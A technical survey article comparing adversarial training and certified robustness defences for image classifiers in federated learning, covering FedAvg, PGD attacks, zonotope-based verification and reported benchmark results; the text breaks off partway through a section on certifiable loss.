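# Certified Defences against Adversarial Examples in Federated Learning, Compared with Adversarial Training

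## Federated learning, adversarial examples and what a certificate promises

In federated learning, many parties train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its own data. The parties, or clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks, and a central server coordinates them and receives only model parameters. As with neural networks in general, someone can often make the trained model misclassify an input, such as a photograph, by altering it slightly, even when a person sees no difference. Clients can defend the model by adversarial training, which means generating such altered inputs during training and fitting the model to them. Researchers then measure the result by attacking the model. A certified defence provides a mathematical proof, for a given input, that no alteration below a stated size changes the prediction. Certified defences usually lower accuracy or require more computation,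 and comparing them with adversarial training takes some care because the percentages in the two literatures measure different things.

### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, named federated learning and introduced its standard algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg). They designed it for phones, which hold photos and typed messages that make good training data but are too private to upload.

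Training runs in rounds. The server picks a random fraction $C$ of the clients and sends them the current parameters $w_t$. Each chosen client $k$ starts from $w_t$ and runs ordinary gradient descent on its own $n_k$ examples: it splits them into minibatches of size $B$, takes one step per minibatch, and goes through the whole dataset $E$ times. That makes $E\,n_k/B$ steps, so a client with 600 examples, minibatches of 10 and five passes takes 300 of them. The client returns its new parameters $w_{t+1}^k$, and the server averages what it receives:

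$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples held by the clients in the sum, so a client with twice the data has twice the weight. The next round starts from $w_{t+1}$.

The server averages parameters, not predictions, and for neural networks nothing guarantees that the average of two good models is a good model. McMahan and colleagues demonstrated the problem on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained pairs of networks on separate samples of 600 images. When the two networks had started from different random parameters, their average was bad; when they had started from the same parameters, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either parent. FedAvg depends on that common start in every round. Non-IID data, where clients' datasets follow different distributions, make matters harder, since one client's loss can then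 be an arbitrarily poor guide to the loss over everybody's data. (A proof of robustness can suffer in averaging too, for related reasons.)

This division of labour determines where a defence can run. Building an adversarial example for training requires the model, an input and its correct label. Training on noisy copies of inputs, or on guaranteed bounds around them, also requires the inputs. The server has neither inputs nor labels. It can clip, reweight or add noise to the parameters, but a defence that trains on the clients' data has to run on the clients. Some defences against malicious clients assume that the server has a clean dataset, but *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) says that real applications hardly ever meet this assumption.

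The clients therefore have to do the extra computation. McMahan and colleagues treated the burden of computation on a phone as almost negligible compared with that of communication, assuming uploads of 1 MB/s or less and phones that take part only while charging on unmetered wi-fi. That assumption is harder to justify for a defence that multiplies the work of every training step. The server also has no direct way of checking that a client did the extra work, because it receives only a set of parameters.

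### Evasion among the threats to federated learning

Attacks on inputs at prediction time are called evasion. The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, September 2026) divides the threats to federated learning into those that steal information and those that impair performance. It puts evasion in the second group, along with poisoning (corrupting training data or model updates), backdoors (hidden triggers that clients plant during training), free-riders who contribute nothing useful, attacks on the communication channel and denial of service. Most of these happen during training, but an evasion attacker can leave training alone and attack the finished model.

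The survey separates white-box attackers, who know the parameters, from black-box attackers, who can only query the model, and adds an "internal" kind, in which one client attacks the others at test time. White-box access is easy to get in federated learning because the server sends the parameters to every client it selects. Raj P V and colleagues also list end users of the deployed service as possible adversaries, but their account of threats has one paragraph on evasion and several pages on poisoning and backdoors, which seems to reflect where the field has put its effort.

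Xiong and colleagues think the balance between research on poisoning and evasion is wrong. They point out that researchers studying poisoning commonly assume an attacker who controls 10% to 25% of the clients, which means many millions of phones for a keyboard app with billions of users. An evasion attack needs only one client. In their threat model, a current or former participant crafts adversarial examples against its own copy of the model, working offline to avoid detection, and then spreads them. The attack works on other models because adversarial examples tend to transfer between models.

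They study FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that penalises local parameters for drifting from the global ones, where the attacker's and victim's models may differ. They derive an upper bound on the difference between the two models' losses on the same adversarial example, which grows with the difference between the two clients' mixes of classes. The bound depends on smoothness assumptions about the loss, and a small difference in loss is not the same as a successful attack, so I read it only as a reason to expect transfer between similar clients. Under plain FedAvg, the attacker does not need transfer because everyone deploys the same global model.

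### A certificate at a single input

Suppose the network gives each class $i$ a score $f_i(x)$ on input $x$ and predicts the class with the highest score. Let $y$ be the correct class. An adversarial example is an input $x' = x + \delta$ for which some wrong class outscores $y$, while the change $\delta$ stays within a perturbation radius $\varepsilon$. Two ways of measuring $\delta$ dominate the literature:

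$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

An L2 bound limits the overall size of the change, which the attacker can concentrate in a few pixels or spread over many. An L-infinity bound limits the change to each value separately and lets the attacker change all of them at once. Researchers usually scale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so an L-infinity radius of 8/255 allows every value to change by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) explain that an L2 radius of 1.0 could allow a change of 255 steps to one pixel, 80 to each of ten pixels, 25 to each of a hundred or 8 to each of a thousand.

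Whether the model is safe at $x$ depends on the worst case. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, write it as a margin, for every wrong class $y'$:

$$l^*(y,y') = \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big( f_{y'}(x') - f_y(x') \big)$$

If this is below zero for every wrong class, no adversarial example exists within the radius. Computing it exactly is intractable for large networks, so people compute an upper or lower bound instead.

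An attack gives a lower bound on the margin $l^*$. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes repeated steps that raise the loss while staying within the radius. A single success proves that the model is not robust at $x$, but a failure shows only that this particular attack did not find an adversarial example, as Cohen and colleagues point out. A verifier instead computes a provable upper bound on $l^*$. If that bound is negative, the verifier issues a certificate. Otherwise, the input may be vulnerable, or the bound may be too loose.

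A certificate therefore holds against every attack within the radius, including attacks not yet invented. It covers only one input, in one norm, at one radius, for one fixed set of parameters, so another round of averaging requires a new one. On a new input with no label, it shows that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Some certificates are also probabilistic. Cohen and colleagues certify the network's majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, rather than the network itself, and ran their procedure with a failure probability of 0.001.

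Certified defences have a clear appeal for federated learning. Xiong and colleagues still describe adversarial training as the only effective defence against evasion in that setting, though they acknowledge that it works only against attacks known at training time and requires a lot of computation. Their assessment omits the few federated studies of certified defences, most of which date from 2021 to 2024.

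### Certified, true and attacked accuracy

Over a test set, three quantities matter. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and that a verifier proves stable within the stated radius. True robust accuracy is the share that the model really does classify correctly under every allowed change. Attacked accuracy is the share that survives a particular attack. For the same model, test inputs, norm and radius,

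$$\text{certified accuracy} \le \text{true robust accuracy} \le \text{attacked accuracy}$$

with a small allowance on the left if the certificate has a failure probability. The left inequality holds because a sound verifier never certifies a vulnerable input, although it may miss robust ones. The right one holds because an attack never breaks a robust input, although it may miss vulnerable ones.

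Nobody can observe the middle quantity directly on a large network. Each test input is either robust or vulnerable, and the gap between the outer two quantities counts the inputs for which neither the verifier nor the attack has settled which. In an example from Maleki and Adibi, a fast, loose verifier certified 14% of the inputs for one network on MNIST, a tighter one that needed more computation certified 22%, and the two together certified 36%. The upper bound was 48%, so 12% of the inputs remained unsettled. The tighter verifier often failed to converge, which is why the looser one could certify inputs that it missed.

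The gap can be far wider after adversarial training. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, which does not involve federation, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a "student" network to imitate an adversarially trained "teacher" of the same architecture while also minimising a provable bound on the worst-case loss. They tested both networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using AutoAttack (a strong standard attack) and a modern verifier.

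| Network | L-infinity radius | Accuracy, unaltered inputs | Attacked accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained teacher | 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| Certified student | 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| Adversarially trained teacher | 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Certified student | 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

At 8/255, the student's true robust accuracy lies between 35.84% and 36.69%, while the teacher's lies between roughly zero and 41.99%. The teacher may well be more robust than the student despite its near-zero lower bound, and it is almost 20 points more accurate on unaltered images. The student's advantage is that its robust accuracy is known to within one percentage point.

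The "about 0%" is based on the first 10 samples, none of which Melis and colleagues could verify within a limit of 1,000 seconds. Ten failures alone would be compatible with a verifiable share of up to about 26% at 95% confidence. But they got the same result in all five of their settings, across three datasets, so the share is probably near zero for this kind of network and this amount of computing time.

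### Why L2 and L-infinity figures do not compare

The ordering breaks down as soon as the norms differ, and they often do. Randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise, the voting method of Cohen and colleagues, certifies L2 radii. Interval bound propagation, which passes a box of possible inputs through the network layer by layer, usually certifies L-infinity radii, and L-infinity is also the usual norm for testing adversarial training. For an input with $d$ values, the two norms obey

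$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values, and the square root of 3,072 is about 55.4. An L2 certificate of radius 0.5 therefore guarantees an L-infinity radius of only 0.5/55.4, or about 0.009. This is about 2.3 brightness steps out of 255, while the usual test allows 8. The guaranteed L-infinity radius is smaller for larger images, and at 224 × 224 pixels the same L2 radius guarantees only about a third of one brightness step.

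An L2 certificate needs a radius of about 1.74 to cover every L-infinity change of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) combined smoothing with adversarial training. Their best CIFAR-10 models had a certified accuracy of 63% at an L2 radius of 0.5 and 25% at 1.75. The 25% is the guaranteed figure to compare with the student's 35.84% at 8/255, because a radius of 0.5 is too small to cover every change of that size.

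That conversion is in turn unfair to smoothing, because an L2 radius of 0.5 also covers an attacker who shifts a single value by half its range, which an L-infinity certificate at 8/255 does not. In the other direction, the L-infinity certificate guarantees an L2 radius of only 8/255, or 0.031. Each certificate covers some changes that the other does not, so a percentage published for one norm cannot be converted into a percentage for the other. One can convert a radius into a weaker guarantee, or certify again in the norm that matters.

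The mismatch still appears in current work. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares accuracy under L-infinity attacks with budgets of 0.05 and 0.15 to certified accuracy at the same radii in L2, and finds attacked accuracy higher in every row. The paper rightly calls this a consistency check and warns that the L2 certificate does not cover the full L-infinity set. The L-infinity set is larger at equal radius, so a stronger attack could push attacked accuracy below the certified figure without contradicting the certificate.

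### Certificates against other threats

Several federated methods certify predictions against corrupted training data or clients, rather than altered test inputs. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) has the server clip the averaged parameters and add noise to them. It certifies that a test prediction would not change if attackers had planted backdoor changes of bounded size in some clients' training data. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) trains many global models on random subsets of the clients and takes a majority vote. The winning label provably stays the same while the number of malicious clients remains below a bound. *Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) studies clients that keep separate models and answer queries jointly. It certifies the combined answer when a minority of clients return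 corrupted outputs, provided that the uncorrupted outputs are similar enough and favour the top class by a wide enough margin.

The word "certified" is confusing here because it is used for different guarantees. Cao and colleagues report a "certified accuracy" of 88% on MNIST with 20 malicious clients out of 1,000, but this figure does not cover changes to the test images. A certificate for test inputs does cover such changes, but it takes the trained parameters as given. If a malicious client has planted a backdoor, the model may assign the attacker's label to an image that carries the trigger, and a verifier may then correctly certify that this wrong label is stable.

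## Adversarial training in the clients

Shah, Dube and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial training in communication constrained federated learning*, write the goal of adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x'), y\big)\Big]$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $L$ for the loss, usually cross-entropy. The inner maximisation is a search of the neighbourhood of $x$ for the input with the highest loss, and the outer minimisation is a search for parameters that keep that loss low.

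Each example has its own maximum, so for a finite training set the objective splits exactly into one part per client. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning*, write it as

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{x'_i} L\big(f_\theta(x'_i),y_i\big)=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, L_k(\theta)$$

where $L_k$ is the average worst-case loss on client $k$'s own data. A client needs nobody else's data to work on its part. If every client took a single gradient step from the same parameters, averaging the results would amount to one gradient step on everybody's data. Most of the trouble with federated adversarial training therefore starts between two rounds of averaging, when each client takes many steps alone.

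### One client's round

Clients approximate the inner maximum with an attack. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Near $x$, the loss is roughly $L(x) + g\cdot\delta$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. If no value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, this expression is largest when every value moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its own gradient:

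$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$$

The approximation gets worse further from $x$. PGD therefore takes smaller steps of size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient after each one, and uses a projection $\Pi$ to bring any value that has left the allowed range back to its edge:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^{(t)}), y)\big)\Big)$$

For CIFAR-10, Shah and colleagues use a radius of 8/255, a step size of 2/255 and ten steps. For each minibatch of 32 images, the client runs the ten steps, which change only the pixels. It then takes one gradient step on the parameters, using the altered images with their original labels. It builds the next minibatch's adversarial examples against the updated parameters. After $E$ passes through its data, the client sends its parameters to the server, as in ordinary federated averaging.

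PGD may miss the worst input, so a low training loss alone does not show whether the model is robust or PGD has become bad at attacking it.

### The first federated experiments

Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020) believed that their paper, *FAT*, was the first to combine federated learning with adversarial training. Their clients alter only part of each minibatch, half of it in the basic experiments, and leave the other images clean. The data was split equally among 51 clients, all of which took part in every round. Zizzo and colleagues compared the result with centralized adversarial training, using PGD as the attack. "Clean accuracy" here means accuracy on unaltered images.

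| Dataset | L-infinity radius | Centralized: clean / attacked | Federated: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.15% / 92.76% | 99.09% / 90.92% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.15 | 89.33% / 80.35% | 88.67% / 69.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.20% / 38.58% | 70.29% / 35.59% |

Zizzo and colleagues call the loss modest, which fits MNIST and CIFAR-10 better than Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), where it was 11 points. The design also made averaging easier, because on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST the clients sent their parameters after a single minibatch, which is close to centralized training with a very large minibatch. The clients' models had little time to drift apart, so drift probably does not explain the Fashion-MNIST result.

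The next experiments used a harder dataset, FE-MNIST, which holds handwritten characters in 62 classes from 3,500 users, each with their own images. In each round, three clients made one pass through their data. Training failed to converge when clients altered half or all of the images in each minibatch. It converged when they altered 10% for the first 200 of the 2,500 rounds and 80% after that. The resulting model had an accuracy of 72.28% on clean images and 33.69% under attack, compared with 82.61% and 0% for ordinary federated averaging.

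Centralized adversarial training reached 82.11% clean accuracy and 37.21% attacked accuracy on the same data, so federation lowered clean accuracy by about ten points and attacked accuracy by three or four. The comparison is inexact because the centralized run used a different optimizer. Finding the schedule also required a search, and jumping to other shares gave attacked accuracies as low as 27.68%. Zizzo and colleagues point out that such a search isn't always feasible in a federation, because nobody has ready access to the data.

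They also attacked the FE-MNIST models again with 100 PGD iterations from 40 random starting points. Attacked accuracy fell by a further 10–20% for every model, including the centralized ones, and they could not explain why. The 33.69% is therefore too high, by an amount that depends on whether the 10–20% is in percentage points or relative to the earlier accuracy.

### Why differing data does more damage here

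Shah and colleagues tested the effect of non-IID data more directly by giving five clients equal amounts of data, first with the same mix of classes (IID) and then with a strong skew. In the skewed CIFAR-10 split, each client held 92% of the images of its own two classes and 2% of those of every other class. Each client made one pass over its own data per round. The researchers used two networks on CIFAR-10 and a small one on EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits. On EMNIST, the radius was 0.3 and the skew was even stronger.

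| Network | Ordinary training, clean: IID → non-IID | Adversarial training, clean: IID → non-IID | Adversarial training, attacked: IID → non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network-in-Network, CIFAR-10 | 87% → 78.5% | 74.5% → 67% | 42% → 36% |
| VGG-9, CIFAR-10 | 90% → 86% | 75% → 68.5% | 44% → 36% |
| Small network, EMNIST | 86.5% → 82.5% | 84% → 84% | 72% → 58% |

When clients had equal class mixes, federated adversarial training matched the centralized version almost exactly. Skewed mixes did not consistently reduce clean accuracy more under adversarial training than under ordinary training. With adversarial training, clean accuracy fell slightly less for Network-in-Network and did not fall at all on EMNIST. Accuracy under attack fell more, losing 14% to 19% of its starting value, compared with 4% to 10% for clean accuracy under ordinary training. On the skewed data, Network-in-Network also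 took about 800 rounds to converge with adversarial training, compared with 300 with ordinary training.

Shah and colleagues attribute the damage to client drift, in which the clients' models move apart between rounds. Drift also occurs in ordinary federated learning, since each client minimises its own loss. Adversarial training adds a feedback loop, because a client's adversarial examples depend on its local model as well as its data. As the model becomes specialised, the examples do too, and training on them specialises the model further. Shah and colleagues tested this by measuring the similarity between the internal representations of two clients' networks. After 50 local passes per round, similarity was generally lower with adversarial training than without it, and the difference was clearest in the layers near the output. This result fits their explanation, though the comparison covered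 only two of five clients and one architecture.

Clients that train against stronger attacks produce parameters that are harder to average. Zhu and colleagues measured drift as the distance between a client's parameters and the average, and found that it grew as they raised the training radius from 1/255 to 4/255 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack had fallen from its peak by the end of training, by 6.33 points when clients trained at 2/255, 11.16 at 4/255 and 13.06 at 8/255.

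Class imbalance may be a second explanation, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) conjecture in *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning*. A client with few pictures of ships can generate few adversarial ships. Adversarial examples take longer to fit than clean ones, so the rare classes fall further behind, and the client's decision boundary shifts in favour of the common classes. On a randomly chosen client, accuracy on clean images and accuracy under attack were both lower for the rare classes than for the common ones.

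The paper's most dramatic figures need some caution. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 78.80% with IID data to 61.10% with non-IID data under ordinary training, and from 58.75% to 15.27% under basic adversarial training. But another table in the paper gives 46.84% for the same combination of FedAvg and PGD training on non-IID data. That table does not name its dataset, but its IID figure of 57.99% is close to the 58.75% for CIFAR-10. The 15.27% may come from a harsher split or a failed training run, so it would be unwise to treat it as the usual effect of non-IID data.

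### Reducing the drift

**FedDynAT.** Shah and colleagues noticed that the number of local passes involves a trade-off that changes during training. Many passes per round gave fast progress early on, but attacked accuracy later fell, since adversarial examples built late in training matter most to the final model. Their method, FedDynAT, starts with many passes and cuts the number at regular intervals:

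$$E_t = E_0\,\gamma^{\lfloor t/F\rfloor}$$

With $E_0=50$, $\gamma=0.5$ and $F=5$, for example, clients make 50 passes in each of the first five rounds, 25 in each of the next five, and so on. FedDynAT also adds a penalty to each client's loss for changing parameters that mattered to the other clients in the previous round. Every client therefore uploads an importance value with each parameter, which doubles the size of the upload.

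On the skewed CIFAR-10 split with five clients, FedDynAT reached 66.8% clean accuracy and 35.9% accuracy under ten-step PGD after 100 rounds. Basic federated adversarial training with one local pass reached 67.5% and 36%, but needed 800 rounds. On EMNIST, both methods reached 83.5% clean accuracy and 58% adversarial accuracy, FedDynAT after 50 rounds and the basic method after 150. FedDynAT therefore reduces communication while achieving about the same final robustness.

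With a budget of 50 rounds, the advantage on CIFAR-10 looks larger, at 35.3% against 27.8% accuracy under attack, but Shah and colleagues chose the baseline's number of local passes by its clean accuracy, which favoured a setting with poor robustness. The falling schedule with ordinary averaging and no penalty reached 34.8%, so with five clients nearly all of the gain came from the schedule. With ten clients the penalty mattered more, raising accuracy under attack from 30% to 32.5%.

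**DBFAT.** Zhang and colleagues changed the client's loss instead. For each image, a client counts the PGD steps $d_i$ needed to make the model misclassify it, as a rough measure of its distance from the decision boundary. Images close to the boundary get more weight:

$$\rho_i = 1 - \frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}$$

A second term pulls the local model's output on the altered image towards the global model's output on the clean one. The global model has learned indirectly from the classes in all clients' data, so it can correct a local model trained on few examples of some classes.

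The experiments had 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues drew the clients' class mixes from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.5, a common method in which smaller parameters give more uneven mixes. At a radius of 0.031, or about 8/255, DBFAT had an accuracy of 52.24% on clean images, 27.02% under 20-step PGD and 21.20% under AutoAttack. The best competing method, AVMixup, had 48.23%, 24.25% and 19.43%, so DBFAT gained about four points on clean images and about two under AutoAttack, the strongest attack.

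Removing the weights lowered clean accuracy by 3.7 points and attacked accuracy by 1.9, a bigger loss than from removing the second term. This is a little surprising, because the formula gives images similar weights. In a minibatch of 32 images that need five steps on average, an image that needs one step gets a weight of 0.99 and one that needs ten gets 0.94. Either such small differences matter a good deal or part of the effect is variation between training runs.

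**SFAT.** Zhu and colleagues' slack federated adversarial training (SFAT) changes how the server averages the clients' updates but not how the clients train. Each client sends its adversarial loss along with its parameters. The server sorts the losses, weighted by dataset size, and multiplies the averaging weight of the clients with the smallest weighted losses by $(1+\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$, which is 1.2 when $\alpha = 1/11$. This reduces the influence of clients with high losses, whose updates Zhu and colleagues expect to be the most biased. Reversing the rule made the results worse, which is consistent with their explanation.

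The SFAT experiments used Shah and colleagues' skewed method to split CIFAR-10, mostly among five clients. With FedAvg, SFAT raised clean accuracy from 58.13% to 63.36%, accuracy under 20-step PGD from 32.56% to 37.14%, and accuracy under AutoAttack from 29.17% to 31.66%. The gain under AutoAttack, the stronger attack, was about half the gain under PGD. On CIFAR-100, the gain under AutoAttack was only 0.22 points (12.23% to 12.45%), while on SVHN it was 2.3 points (66.59% to 68.89%).

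SFAT gives more weight to clients with low losses, which makes its objective a lower bound on the federation's worst-case loss. PGD's estimate of each client's worst-case loss is already a lower bound, so both steps can underestimate the true loss. Certified training uses an upper bound instead. SFAT also relies on losses that the clients report themselves, so a dishonest client could gain influence by reporting a low one.

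According to *Federated Adversarial Training with Transformers* (2022), Chen and colleagues calibrate each client's logits (the raw class scores) to counter the instability and loss of clean accuracy in federated adversarial training. They tested this on convolutional networks with up to 100 clients.

### Pre-trained models and small devices

The methods above all train one global model. *Lorica* (Qi, Xue and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each client its own version of a large vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet, a big public image collection. Each client freezes the pre-trained weights, adds small trainable matrices to the layers, and trains these matrices and a final classifier on PGD examples. It keeps the classifier and sends only the matrices to the server. The server gives more weight to matrices that resemble those of other clients and filters out extreme ones, partly to protect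 against malicious clients. In a second phase, each client picks a few layers whose retraining should do little harm to robustness and trains them on clean images to recover accuracy.

Qi and colleagues report that, with 15 clients on CIFAR-10, Lorica had a clean accuracy of 60.83% and an accuracy of 57.52% under PGD attack, compared with 53.56% and 44.94% for DBFAT on the same transformer. Their headline improvements of up to 55.0% in clean accuracy and 35.3% in robustness are relative gains over the weakest baseline. Lorica beat Sylva, their own previous method, by 1.8 points in clean accuracy and 2.5 points under attack. By default, they split the classes fairly evenly among clients, with a Dirichlet parameter of 10, whereas Zhang and colleagues used 0.5. Lorica kept its lead when Qi and colleagues tested more uneven splits.

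The accuracies under attack are hard to trust, because several baselines score higher there than on clean images. On CIFAR-100, basic adversarial training with FedAvg reaches 12.45% accuracy on clean images and 25.27% under PGD. True robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker is allowed to leave the image unchanged, so this model's robust accuracy is at most 12.45%. One possible cause of the higher score under PGD is that the network learned to recognise the pattern PGD leaves on an image.

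Lorica's own results have a milder version of the same problem. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 57.52% under PGD but 54.26% under single-step FGSM, which should be the weaker attack. Accuracy is lower still, at 53.18%, under PAP, an attack that uses only the public pre-trained model and not the client's fine-tuned one. Unless the attacks had different budgets, PGD missed adversarial examples that simpler attacks found, and 57.52% overstates the robustness.

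In *SAFE* (2026), a federated method for brain-computer interfaces, clients generate adversarial examples from their own data with FGSM under an L-infinity bound, train on them and send the parameters to the server. The method uses FGSM because computing power is limited, and FGSM needs one gradient per example where the PGD of Shah and colleagues needs ten. But FGSM is a much weaker attack. Zhu and colleagues' basic adversarially trained model on SVHN had an accuracy of 88.13% under FGSM but only 68.98% under 20-step PGD. It is also well known that a network trained against a single-step attack can learn to resist that attack while multi-step attacks still succeed. Accuracy under FGSM is therefore weak evidence that a model trained this way is robust.

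### The attacks behind the figures

On CIFAR-10, the main federated results on attacked accuracy look like this:

| Study and method | Clients and class mixes | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zizzo and colleagues, FAT | 51, equal shares | 70.29% | 35.59% | not reported |
| Shah and colleagues, FedDynAT | 5, strong skew | 66.8% | 35.9% | not reported |
| Zhang and colleagues, DBFAT | 100, Dirichlet 0.5 | 52.24% | 27.02% | 21.20% |
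| Zhu and colleagues, SFAT | mostly 5, skewed | 63.36% | 37.14% | 31.66% |
| Qi and colleagues, Lorica | 15, Dirichlet 10 | 60.83% | 57.52% | not reported |

The rows can't be read as a ranking because the networks, splits and numbers of clients differ, and Lorica's figures are averages over personalized models that started from ImageNet weights. The attacks also differ, which matters at least as much. Shah and colleagues tested with the same ten-step PGD that their clients trained on. Zhang and colleagues used FGSM, PGD, two other gradient attacks (MIM and CW), AutoAttack and, in some experiments, Square, which needs no gradients. Zhu and colleagues used FGSM, PGD, CW and AutoAttack. Qi and colleagues used FGSM, PGD, PAP and SparseFool, which changes only a few pixels.

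AutoAttack runs several attacks and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. In the two studies that used it, accuracy was five to six percentage points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. If the FAT and FedDynAT models lost as much, their accuracy under AutoAttack would be about 30%, but nobody knows whether they would.

An adaptive attack is a stronger test because the attacker designs it around the particular defence. None of the five studies reports an adaptive attack against its own method in its main experiments. So even the best-tested figures, such as SFAT's 31.66%, are upper bounds, and an untried attack could lower them.

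Personalized models make attacks harder for the malicious participant in Xiong and colleagues' 2026 study of transferable attacks, because its copy of the model differs from the victim's. A participant in Lorica knows the public transformer and the shared matrices but not another client's classifier. PAP comes closest to that situation, although its attacker knows only the public transformer. An attack that also used the shared matrices could well do better than PAP.

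Zizzo and colleagues show most clearly how far a PGD result can mislead. They tested Krum, a defence against malicious clients in which the server keeps only the client update closest to its neighbours. They controlled 24 of the 51 clients and submitted updates that flattened the gradients PGD relies on without making the model robust. On MNIST, the resulting global model had 81.99% accuracy under standard PGD, almost the same as the honestly trained model's 81.82%. When they rescaled the model's class scores before computing the gradient, accuracy under attack dropped to 0.29%.

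## How much of an adversarially trained federated model can be certified

Malicious clients can give the server a model that does well against standard PGD but fails under a slightly different attack, as the Krum experiment showed. *Certified Federated Adversarial Training* (Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) proposed that the server also run a verifier. Clients train adversarially as before, and the server tries to prove that the combined model is stable on images it has kept back. If the results get much worse from one round to the next, the server discards the new model. The verifier was meant to catch tampering, but the experiments also measured how much of an honestly trained federated model it can certify.

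### Abstract interpretation and zonotopes

The server's verifier is DeepZ, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues introduced in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018). It relies on abstract interpretation, a classic method for proving properties of computer programs that Gehr, Mirman and colleagues had applied to neural networks in *AI2* (2018). The verifier starts with a shape that contains every allowed alteration of an input and passes it through the network layer by layer. After each layer, the new shape must contain every output the layer could produce from the old one, but it may also contain outputs that can't occur. If the correct class has the highest score everywhere in the final shape, no allowed alteration changes the prediction.

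The simplest shape is a box, which has a separate lower and upper limit for each value. DeepZ uses a zonotope, in which each value is a centre plus multiples of noise symbols $e_i$:

$$\hat x = a_0 + a_1 e_1 + \dots + a_p e_p, \qquad -1 \le e_i \le 1$$

For an MNIST image, the centres are the brightness values of the 784 pixels, and each pixel has its own noise symbol with the perturbation radius as its coefficient. Values deeper in the network can share symbols, so the zonotope, unlike a box, captures how they vary together.

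Zizzo and colleagues illustrate the method with two inputs that each lie between 0 and 0.5:

$$\hat x_1 = 0.25 + 0.25e_1, \qquad \hat x_2 = 0.25 + 0.25e_2$$

A layer computes $x_3 = 2x_1 + x_2$ and $x_4 = x_1 - x_2$, which gives

$$\hat x_3 = 0.75 + 0.5e_1 + 0.25e_2, \qquad \hat x_4 = 0.25e_1 - 0.25e_2$$

This step is exact. $x_3$ ranges from 0 to 1.5 and $x_4$ from −0.5 to 0.5, but not every combination is possible. If $x_3$ is 1.5, for example, both inputs must be 0.5, so $x_4$ must be 0. The zonotope is a parallelogram with an area of 0.75, half the area of the box with the same limits.

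Next comes a ReLU, the common network component that replaces negative values with zero. It leaves $x_3$ alone, since $x_3$ is never negative. But $x_4$ may have either sign, and a zonotope cannot represent the bend at zero exactly. For a value between $l$ and $u$, DeepZ encloses the bend in a parallelogram and adds a new noise symbol to cover its height:

$$\hat y = \lambda \hat x + \mu + \mu\, e_{\text{new}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{u}{u-l}, \quad \mu = -\frac{u\,l}{2(u-l)}$$

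Other slopes $\lambda$ would also be sound, but Singh and colleagues proved that this one gives the parallelogram with the smallest area. In the example, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and $\mu$ is 0.125, so

$$\hat y = 0.125 + 0.125e_1 - 0.125e_2 + 0.125e_3$$

This ranges from −0.25 to 0.5, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

Extending the example by one step gives a certificate. Suppose the correct class has the score $x_3 + b$, for some constant $b$, and the only wrong class has the score $y$. The correct class leads by at least $b$ for every input in the range, but the zonotope proves a lead of only $b - 0.25$, and the box proves only $b - 0.5$. If $b$ is 0.3, the zonotope certifies the prediction and the box does not. If $b$ is 0.1, neither can certify the prediction, even though no allowed input changes it.

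### The certifiable loss and the server's check

Certified accuracy records only whether each proof succeeded. Zizzo and colleagues therefore also track a certifiable loss, which measures how far a proof fell short. For an image of class $y$, with $z_q$ as the zonotope for the score of class $q$, it is

$$L(z,y) = \max\Big(0,\; \max_{q \ne y}\,(z_q - z_y)\Big)$$

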